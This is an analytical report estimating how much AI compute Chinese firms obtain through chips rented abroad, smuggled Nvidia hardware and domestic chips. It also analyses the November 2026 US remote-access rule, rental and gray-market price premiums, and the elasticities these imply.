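King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets the widest bounds. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, removing the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American laboratories leaves 11 million, and sorting out the remaining buyers leaves about 9 million. This is the most Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and it includes chips that American and European businesses are already using. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from leases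 that journalists have reported, and King considers it closer to the truth.

ChinaTalk gave each known foreign project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered leases, and drew repeatedly from those ranges. The median total was 1,026,000 H100e. The multiplier is essentially a guess and has a large effect. If the known projects came to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million.

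A companion article at ChinaTalk instead estimates how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100e in total. Subtracting the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China leaves about a million for rented chips. But if the estimate of total need is off by 20 percent, the rented part could be as low as 420,000 or as high as 1.5 million.

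| Source | Basis | Rented compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | Reported leases | 670,000 |
| King, May 2026 | All chips for rent, less those set aside for US laboratories | 9 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Known projects plus an allowance for hidden ones | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Total need less chips in China | About 1 million |
| IFP, before the rule | Projection for the end of 2026 | About 1 million |
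| IFP, before the rule | Projection for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million |

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that chips rented abroad supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms (The Straits Times). ChinaTalk's figures imply 36 percent. A reasonable estimate of the rented compute for 2026 is a million H100 equivalents, give or take a factor of two. The agreement between analysts is not strong confirmation, since they probably rely on many of the same press reports.

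Estimates of China's domestic chip stock also differ. ChinaTalk's million rented H100e adds 56 percent to the chips it counts inside China, but King says a million would add at least 80 percent, which implies a domestic stock of under 1.3 million. An analyst who took the rented share from one source and the domestic stock from the other would misjudge how much compute a ban removes.

### Measuring the wedge with rental prices

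An analyst can measure the price wedge directly by dividing the rent for a chip in China by the rent for the same chip elsewhere. Unlike a purchase price, rent covers wear, upkeep and usually electricity. The table converts Chinese monthly rents for eight-chip servers to dollars per chip-hour at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Chip | In China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.75 (older report) | $1.25 (same report, United States) |
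| A100 | $0.97 (October 2026) | No matching figure |
| H100 | $2.05 (September 2026) | No matching figure |
| H200 | $3.27 (October 2026, five-year contract) | $3.15 (April 2026, spot) |
| B300 | Up to $4.71 (April 2026, short-term) | $4.95 (April 2026, spot, for the similar B200) |

The recent Chinese figures come from Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), and the B300 rent comes from The Next Web (2026). Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, reports the foreign prices for the H200 and B200.

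On these numbers there was almost no wedge before the rule, but the comparison is fragile. The two H200 prices are six months apart, and a five-year contract normally costs less per hour than a spot rental, so a like-for-like gap would probably be larger. For the B200, the April rent in China gives a wedge of 2 if it is compared with the early March price of $2.31 an hour, rather than slightly below 1. A sound estimate would compare rents for the same chip, in the same week and for the same contract length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a suitable foreign series, a one-year H100 index based on surveys of buyers and neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) and checked against transactions.

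It would make sense for AI chip rents to be only slightly higher in China than abroad, even while smuggled servers sold at large premiums. As long as a developer could rent in Johor at the world price, a Chinese owner could not charge much more for work that could be moved there.

Posted rents can also understate scarcity. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server in September 2026, well above the usual 82,500, and found none available. When buyers can't get chips at the posted price, the virtual price is higher.

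Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* cites a Financial Times report that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. Losing a supplier cannot by itself push the price below the world level, so demand for those chips in China must have been weak relative to the stock. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought nearly 200,000 A100s before October 2022, and others were smuggled in. The low rents implied that the controls hardly hindered developers whose work fitted on eight A100s. But the controls were meant to deny China clusters of thousands of newer chips, and these rents don't show what such a cluster would cost.

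That surplus is gone. The A100 now rents for about 30 percent more in China than in the older report, although chips normally get cheaper with age. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) puts the earlier rent for an H100 server at 50,000 to 60,000 yuan a month, so the September 2026 average was 38 to 65 percent higher. Rents were also rising outside China, so only the difference between the two increases could be due to the controls.

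Rents also show how customers value one chip against another. In September a customer who wanted 16 H100 servers would accept 10 H200 servers instead, and so valued each H200 at about 1.6 H100s, though H100e counts the two chips as equal. An Ascend 910C server rented for about 65,000 yuan, or 79 percent of the H100 rent. If it also holds eight chips, it has about 76 percent of the H100 server's 16-bit arithmetic, so the rent per operation was nearly the same for Huawei's chips as for Nvidia's. This supports the view that Huawei rations its chips at a price below their market value. However, these figures are asking rents, and during a shortage customers may accept a chip they would normally reject.

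### The rule of November 2026

Before the rule, the United States restricted who could own the chips more tightly than who could use them. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license to buy advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Renting them from a non-Chinese owner remained largely unrestricted.

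The November rule applies to foreign data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Separate data centers count as one if they share work as a unified whole. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to such a data center, knowing of that use, needs a license. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which have 15,832 TPP each, or about 330 B300s. Tencent's lease in Japan is more than forty times the threshold.

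The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review, a data center needs authorization to start using its chips for Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. BIS reviews applications case by case.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' use. It exempts recipients with American parent companies if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Japanese data center still needs a license if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold, even though Japan is not among the five countries.

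The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content for users. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content do not qualify. Tencent, which gave advertising and recommendations priority for its best chips in 2025, could therefore keep some foreign capacity, but not for training language models.

### Legal doubt and enforcement

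BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have explicitly given it the power to regulate this service. The House of Representatives passed a bill to that effect, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The main legal argument for the rule is that BIS may regulate what happens to an American chip after export, and that a change in the chip's use counts as a new transfer.

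Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of BIS's claims about earlier leases as significant but contestable. The rule is also vague about penalties. An existing provider that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions", which would hurt an operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips much more than one that doesn't.

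Enforcement depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. Suppliers have to keep records of the data center operator's checks on who owns each customer and treat missing information as a warning sign. But an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times, in the story CNA carried, that the 90 days were passing without any guidance from BIS on how to apply for a license.

These requirements could also produce the data that analysts lack. If existing providers apply for licenses, BIS will learn how much compute each one rents to Chinese companies, and the monthly reports will show BIS where many new chips go. BIS may keep the figures confidential, and they will not include operators that refuse to apply.

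The Carnegie Endowment argues that letting Chinese developers keep renting chips abroad preserves American market share, visibility into Chinese activity, and leverage for later. The leverage argument has some force, because Washington can cut off a lease within months but can't take back a chip that is already in China. However, Washington would lose that leverage by using it, and the threat of a cutoff has already given Chinese developers a reason to favor domestic chips.

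### The rule as a natural experiment

Suppose rented compute was 30 percent of the total and all of it disappears. If Chinese supply cannot expand and the demand elasticity is 1, Model B predicts that the price of compute in China rises to 1.43 times its old level. If the demand elasticity is 0.5, the price roughly doubles. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, the price rises to 1.27 times its old level, and Chinese developers keep 79 percent of their compute.

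An analyst can run this calculation in reverse. With s as the share of compute that the rule removes, P as the new price divided by the old one, and C as the share of compute that remains,

ε = −ln C ÷ ln P

η + ε = −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln P

If rents in China rise 27 percent relative to the rest of the world and compute falls 21 percent, then ε is about 1 and η is about 0.5. Analysts could not estimate these values from earlier controls because they saw quantities fall but did not see prices. Here they need three measurements: the share removed, from leases and licenses; the change in Chinese rents relative to foreign rents; and the change in the total compute that Chinese companies use, which is the hardest to measure.

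Chip rents in Southeast Asia would be a useful check on whether the rule is working. If it is, they should fall as data centers there lose Chinese tenants, while rents in China rise. If rents rise everywhere, growing demand for AI is the more likely cause.

The comparison also has to allow for growth. Before the rule, IFP projected that the compute Chinese firms could rent abroad would rise from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million during 2027. If it is still at 1 million at the end of that year, a simple before-and-after comparison would show no effect, but Chinese firms would have 1.8 million H100e less than projected, about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

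Some users fall outside the rule and could serve as comparison groups. One group is Chinese companies that rent less than 12 million TPP, although they tend to run smaller jobs than the laboratories. Another is companies that rent chips for recommender systems, which resemble the affected firms more closely because many of them are the same firms. This overlap is also a problem, since a firm that loses its training capacity may change how it uses its other computing capacity.

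Other events around the same time make it harder to isolate the rule's effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to give at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, though only in new deals. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China two days before the rule took effect. On November 20, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (The Jakarta Post, *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad*, 2026). The US government then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that it suspects of diverting chips to China.

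Buyers also expected a restriction. Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese companies were rushing to rent foreign capacity, and lenders had spent the previous couple of months adding protections such as large termination fees. Rents just before the rule probably already included part of its effect, so rents from the summer of 2026, adjusted for worldwide demand, would make a better baseline.

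### The first responses

Lenders reacted within days. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* and The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* describe the loans in the table.

| Deal | Chinese customer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion loan, Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | ByteDance, among others | Some lenders delayed |
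| $480 million loan, Aolani, Malaysia | ByteDance | Banks paused work |
| $372 million loan, Digital Halo, Malaysia | Alibaba, among others | One bank declined |
| $300 million loan, GMI Cloud, Thailand | Tencent | At least one fund declined |
| $150 million lease, Indonesia | Moonshot | Moonshot withdrew |

The four loans total about $7.8 billion, or 16 percent of the $49 billion that data center companies in Asia and the Pacific have borrowed since 2023. Most of the four have been delayed but not cancelled.

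Hardware deliveries also slowed after Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA reported that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt reportedly applies to whole countries, so it may affect customers with no Chinese clients. If sellers are being as cautious as they were after the 2007 China rule, tenants from other countries are a poor comparison group, and estimates will mix the effects of the current rule's requirements with the effects of sellers' fear of breaking it.

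DayOne is ending an 18-megawatt lease with a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. By Epoch AI's ratios, 18 megawatts can power 12,000 to 23,000 H100e. DayOne acted because of the blacklisting, so an analyst should not count this capacity as lost to the remote access rule.

Chinese companies also expect to lose compute. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers, and Tencent's president said that less access to advanced chips could delay its next model. These early responses mostly concern future supply. A paused loan removes chips that would have arrived in 2027, and existing leases can continue until February. Total compute may therefore barely change in the first three months, and a study that ended at New Year would find an effect close to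 zero even if the rule later proved severe.

Uncertainty about the restriction may also delay substitution. A developer that expects a license, or expects a court to strike down the rule, has little reason to spend millions of dollars moving its training software to Ascend chips. Its response this winter would then understate how willing it would be to switch if the restriction became permanent.

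The supply of rented chips might not recover if the US government reversed its policy. Analysts at the credit rating agency S&P wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably remain more cautious "even if the new rule were reversed tomorrow". If they did, supply would return more slowly than it disappeared, and an elasticity estimated during the cutoff would overstate how quickly rented compute could recover.

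## Gray-market imports: quantities and price premiums

Estimating the supply elasticity of smuggled chips requires both their price premium and the quantity sold. Analysts have fairly good evidence on the premium, because selling banned Nvidia servers is legal inside China and resellers quote prices openly, but they have only rough estimates of the quantity.

### Counting the same chips from both ends

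Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer in China, so counting diversions and counting sales should give roughly the same total.

For the first count, Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the compute: one concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other concerns chips that the neocloud Megaspeed imported but that Nvidia did not find in its data centers (111,000). Epoch AI then applied three corrections, which an analyst can follow using the middle of each range:

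1. Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. This leaves about 191,000 H100e.
2. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI put their accuracy at about 80 percent, which leaves 153,000.
3. Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. If investigators and reporters detect 25 percent of it, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000.

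Epoch AI repeatedly drew each input from its range and got a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters most. The table changes only that number in the simplified calculation.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

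Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25 percent draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It is higher than the rates for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

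A detection rate lower than assumed raises the estimated total by more than an equally large error in the other direction reduces it. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, the average of the two totals is about 960,000, which is 56 percent higher than the total at the average rate of 25 percent. Using one rate for every case is also a simplification, since large schemes are probably easier to notice. If investigators detect 60 percent of the volume in schemes as large as the two biggest and 10 percent of the rest, the total falls to about 455,000, more than half of it from small schemes.

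Another difficulty is that a new allegation may mean either that more chips were smuggled than estimated or that a larger share of them has been detected. In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify the figure, and that the report covered both physical shipments and remote access to data centers in Southeast Asia. If an analyst replaced Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed with this larger figure, again assumed that half the chips arrived, and kept the detection rate at 25 percent, the estimated total would rise from 610,000 to about 820,000. If the total had been 610,000 all along, the detection rate would now be about a third.

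ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 also rose, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, when the Supermicro case became public. Estimates that rise with each indictment depend partly on how much investigators have uncovered.

### The resale count and the blend

For the second count, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024 and had spoken to only some of them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips, which gives 118,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to 144,000.

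The typical vendor's sales are a poor guide to the average, though. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few dealers are far larger than the rest, the average is about 2,700 chips per vendor and the total is about 247,000. Epoch AI's model falls between these two approaches.

There is some evidence that the average network sells many chips. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described eight networks that had each shown reporters evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One reported order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, each network would have sold at least 2,000 chips. But reporters are more likely to find large dealers than small ones, so the average across all networks is probably lower.

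The resale count has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count because court documents often include quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging draws from the two counts makes the estimate look more certain and raises its median. For example, if each count is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.25 million, each has a median of 500,000, but their average has a median of 725,000, and the chance of the highest value falls from one in three to one in nine. If both counts measure the same total, a more standard method is to favor values that are likely under both. Treating the counts as independent and lognormal, this gives about 600,000, with an interval from 270,000 to 1.3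 million. The choice of method changes the central estimate by only about 10 percent, much less than the detection rate does.

The two counts are not fully independent either. Three dealers with substantial sales appear in both databases, and some of the smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported in mid-2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the blended interval.

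### Where the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates differ

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first of these estimates. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulated small resellers and large cloud companies separately and arrived at about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison puts all three on the same basis:

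| Median estimate | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Through 2025, H100e | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's compute estimate is 54 percent higher than CNAS's in each year. For 2024, Epoch AI counts 24 percent more chips. It also counts 24 percent more compute per chip, because it assumes that 83 percent were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67 percent and includes more A100s. For 2025, it counts 30 percent more chips, and 19 percent more compute per chip because it assumes that about half were Blackwells. The mix of chips therefore contributes almost as much to the gap as the number of chips. ChinaTalk's total differs from the sum of the two years above it because it counted each of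 the 140,000 chips for 2024 as a full H100e.

The intervals overlap widely, and CNAS's for 2024 runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. The agreement among the medians is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for vendors.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they did not yet have. Even an accurate figure would measure only the stock on one date, and estimating annual sales from it would require knowing how quickly sellers replace that stock.

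### A gap in the customs records

Customs records provide a check that depends much less on journalists. According to a September 2026 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, because exporters have a strong reason to hide banned servers from Malaysian customs and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

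At the Supermicro case's ratio of $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e, Malaysia's contribution would be about 180,000 H100e. If the importers declared resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, it would be 90,000 to 120,000. Across these estimates, Malaysia would account for between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's median total.

There are several innocent explanations for part of the gap:

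- **Country of origin.** Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to Singapore and a trader there sells it to China, China may record a Malaysian import while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make many servers. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn assembles them in Johor, where Supermicro's new factory can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.
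- **Product codes.** The two countries may classify the same machine differently, and the codes for computer systems do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out.
- **Transit.** Many countries leave goods that only pass through a free trade zone out of their export statistics.
- **Freight and insurance.** Malaysia's export values leave these out, as CEIC's *Malaysia Total Exports to China* notes, but they add only a few percent.

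China records far more imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records exports to China, even for ordinary goods. China recorded $110.6 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024, including $30.5 billion of electrical equipment (Trading Economics, *China Imports from Malaysia of Electrical, electronic equipment*). Malaysia recorded $44.1 billion of exports to China in 2025, including $17.8 billion of electrical equipment (Trading Economics, *Malaysia Exports to China*). Although the years differ, the Chinese figure is 2.5 times the Malaysian one for all goods and 1.7 times for electrical equipment. For servers, it is 6.3 times. If the ratio for servers were the same as for these broader categories, China would have recorded $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion of server imports, and $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion would be unexplained rather than $3.2 billion.

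Malaysia's trade minister said in July 2025 that officials had found no evidence of large-scale smuggling and that the country's new data centers explained the demand for AI chips (Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025)). Data centers and smuggling could each account for part of the demand. Malaysia imported about $11.3 billion of GPUs between January 2024 and April 2025, according to Taiwanese figures in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Even if all of the $3.2 billion was smuggled, most of the chips that entered Malaysia did not go on to China by this route.

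Seizures are a poor measure of the flow. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is 816 chips, compared with the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates reached China in 2025. Customs data also miss chips that entered China undeclared or through other countries. A monthly comparison would be more informative, because a gap caused by smuggling, unlike one caused by accounting, should change when enforcement does.

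### What a price premium measures

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sold for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, equivalent to a tariff of 50 to 100 percent. Premiums on individual deals varied more. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent. Another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent.

Whether the premium overstates or understates the buyer's loss depends on supply. Suppose a developer with a demand elasticity of 1 would buy 1,000 chips at 100 each, and smugglers offer any number at 150. Replacing a chip then costs the developer at most an extra 50, and less if a Chinese or rented chip does the job more cheaply. Multiplying the premium of 50 by 1,000 chips gives an upper limit of 50,000 on the loss. The actual loss is about 40,500, because the developer buys only 667 chips and the ones it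 gives up are worth less than 150 each to it.

Now suppose smugglers still charge 150 but can deliver only 300 chips. The developer would have paid 333 for the 300th, so the tariff equivalent is 233 percent rather than 50 percent. The developer's loss is about 65,400, but the quoted premium has not changed, so it understates the loss when sellers ration chips.

Smuggled chips also have drawbacks that their price does not reflect. Nvidia does not service them, and if breakdowns reduce their useful work by 10 percent, a price of 1.5 per chip becomes 1.67 per unit of effective compute. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions, according to sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The premium is not an upper limit for these companies, because they would turn down a smuggled server even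 at the normal price.

### Premiums in 2026

The best-documented price is for a server with eight B300s. A Reuters report in The Standard gives prices for late 2025 and April 2026. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites the Financial Times for June. The latest prices come from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which cites three resellers quoted by the South China Morning Post.

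| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 5 to 6 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

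The last two rows are about a week apart and give nearly the same Chinese price, so most of the difference between their ratios comes from the American price. Using April's American price would also lower the June ratio from 2.8 to 2.0. An analyst should therefore use one American price series throughout, preferably of actual sales. The 5.5-fold rise in the Chinese price over about a year is more reliable than any of the premiums.

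Reuters' sources attributed the spring increase to strong demand for compute and a crackdown that followed the Supermicro prosecution in March. In June, Chinese sellers told the Financial Times that buyers were turning to older chips. The price of a server with A100s had risen from about 200,000 to 600,000 yuan since late 2025 (Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*). Measured by 8-bit speed, an A100 server cost about a third as much per H100e as a B300 server in late 2025 and just over half as much in June. Demand was spilling over into weaker chips, and the supply of A100s could not expand because Nvidia no longer makes them.

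These are mostly asking prices, but financial documents give a rough check. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* reports that Bloomberg found a Chinese company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The loan works out to 1.33 million yuan per chip, about half of what resellers were asking in December. Lenders normally advance less than the collateral is worth, so the rack was probably worth more than the loan, unless other assets also secured the loan. The loan alone is 3.5 to 4.7 times the $3 million to $4 million assumed earlier as the price abroad of Nvidia's slightly older rack.

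Rents suggest a much smaller gap between Chinese and American prices. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December, while American rents fell by about 7 percent from their October level, so Chinese rents rose about 18 percent relative to American ones. Freedom Bunker calculates that the $3 million price of a server would pay for about six years of round-the-clock rental in the United States. In April, a server in China cost about as much as 37 months of rent there at the highest reported rate. For the same ratio to hold at December's price, Chinese rents would have to be near 600,000 yuan a month, compared with 190,000 in April.

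Either few servers sell at 22 million yuan, or posted rents understate the shortage. One Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had "long been out of stock" for both purchase and rent, and others reported waits of several weeks or longer for purchases. These reports suggest rationing, in which case even a high premium may understate the loss to buyers who cannot get a chip. Buyers may also be paying more because they expect future scarcity, since a server bought now may earn higher rents later.

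The premium also depends on the foreign price. Since the November rule, operators in Southeast Asia have put an unusually large number of used B300s up for sale, according to a Goldman Sachs specialist quoted by Freedom Bunker. A glut abroad lowers that price and widens the premium, even if Chinese buyers are no worse off.

### The H20 ban as a test of smuggled supply

The ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025 looks like a good opportunity to estimate how smuggled supply responds to price. It took a legal chip away from Chinese buyers and so increased demand for smuggled ones, without directly making smuggling harder. If the quantity of smuggled chips changed from Q₀ to Q₁ and their price from P₀ to P₁, the supply elasticity would be

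η = ln(Q₁ ÷ Q₀) ÷ ln(P₁ ÷ P₀)

The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in those roughly three months, and that one dealer sold nearly $400 million. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. This gives a minimum for Q₁ but none of the other three numbers. If the price rose by 20 percent, the implied elasticity would be 3.8 if quantity doubled and 1.2 if quantity rose by 25 percent.

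Without a baseline, the Financial Times's $1 billion figure is not by itself evidence that smuggling surged during the ban. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 52,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban, which is more than the Financial Times found during it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI estimated all smuggling and the Financial Times counted only what its reporters found. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 don't show whether there was a surge either, because they assume one. Based on the same Financial Times report, Epoch AI set the upper limit on dealers' sales at 40,000 chips a year during the ban, compared with 12,000 at other times. An elasticity calculated from the resulting increase would partly reflect that assumption.

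Smuggled supply was probably growing anyway. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme that had been expanding for some time, and some of those servers may be part of the $1 billion reported by the Financial Times. Blackwell chips, including the B200, the most sought-after smuggled chip, were also becoming available worldwide. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while the reported premium fell from as much as 100 percent in some 2024 deals to about 15 percent on B300 servers in late 2025. These premiums are for different chips, but the formula would give a negative elasticity, probably because smugglers became better at supplying chips at any given price.

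ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100e, before the H20 ban. Spread over five quarters, that is about 300,000 chips and 45,000 H100e a quarter, so the reported smuggling matched the processing power lost to the ban. But even if every smuggled chip had the 192 gigabytes of a Blackwell, together they had only a sixth of the lost H20s' memory. They therefore could not have replaced the H20 in most of its work, which was inference. Still, demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken when Washington lifted the ban in July, which suggests that some buyers treated them and H20s as substitutes.

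The crackdown of 2026 reduced the supply of smuggled chips, so its effect on price and quantity would reflect the buyers' demand elasticity rather than the smugglers' supply elasticity. If nothing else had changed, a 5.5-fold price rise would have cut purchases by 82 percent at a demand elasticity of 1 and by 57 percent at 0.5. Purchases probably fell by less because demand was growing at the same time. Morgan Stanley reported that the use of several leading Chinese models in February and March was six to seven times December's level. Epoch AI's count ends in December 2025, before the crackdown, so it doesn't measure the fall in purchases.

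## Adding up the routes: how much of the denied compute is replaced

A Chinese company can rent compute, smuggle chips and buy domestic ones at the same time, so the effect of a control depends on what all the routes supply together. The replacement rate is the share of the denied compute that these routes replace. Calculating it requires the total compute Chinese companies have and the total they would have had without the control. Several analysts have estimated the first total. The second is mostly assumption, and it affects the answer more.

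### The procedure

1. Fix a date and a unit, including how chips convert to H100e. China's compute grows so quickly that totals from two different seasons are not comparable.
2. Choose a counterfactual: the total compute that Chinese companies would have had, C₀, and the share of it, s, that would have come from the chips the control denies them.
3. Estimate what each route supplied by that date, with a low and a high figure.
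4. Remove any compute that appears under two routes.
5. Add the routes to get the actual total, C₁, and calculate

replacement rate = [C₁ − (1 − s)·C₀] ÷ (s·C₀)

The formula subtracts (1 − s)·C₀ because buyers would have had that compute from other sources even without the controls. Suppose they would have had 100 units, 80 of them from controlled chips, and now have 60. They have kept 60 percent of their compute, but 20 of those 60 units would have come from other sources anyway, so the other routes have replaced only 40 of the 80 denied units, or 50 percent.

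### How much compute Chinese companies have

ChinaTalk added up the routes in April 2026, converting chips by their peak 8-bit arithmetic, or an equivalent format:

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
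| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

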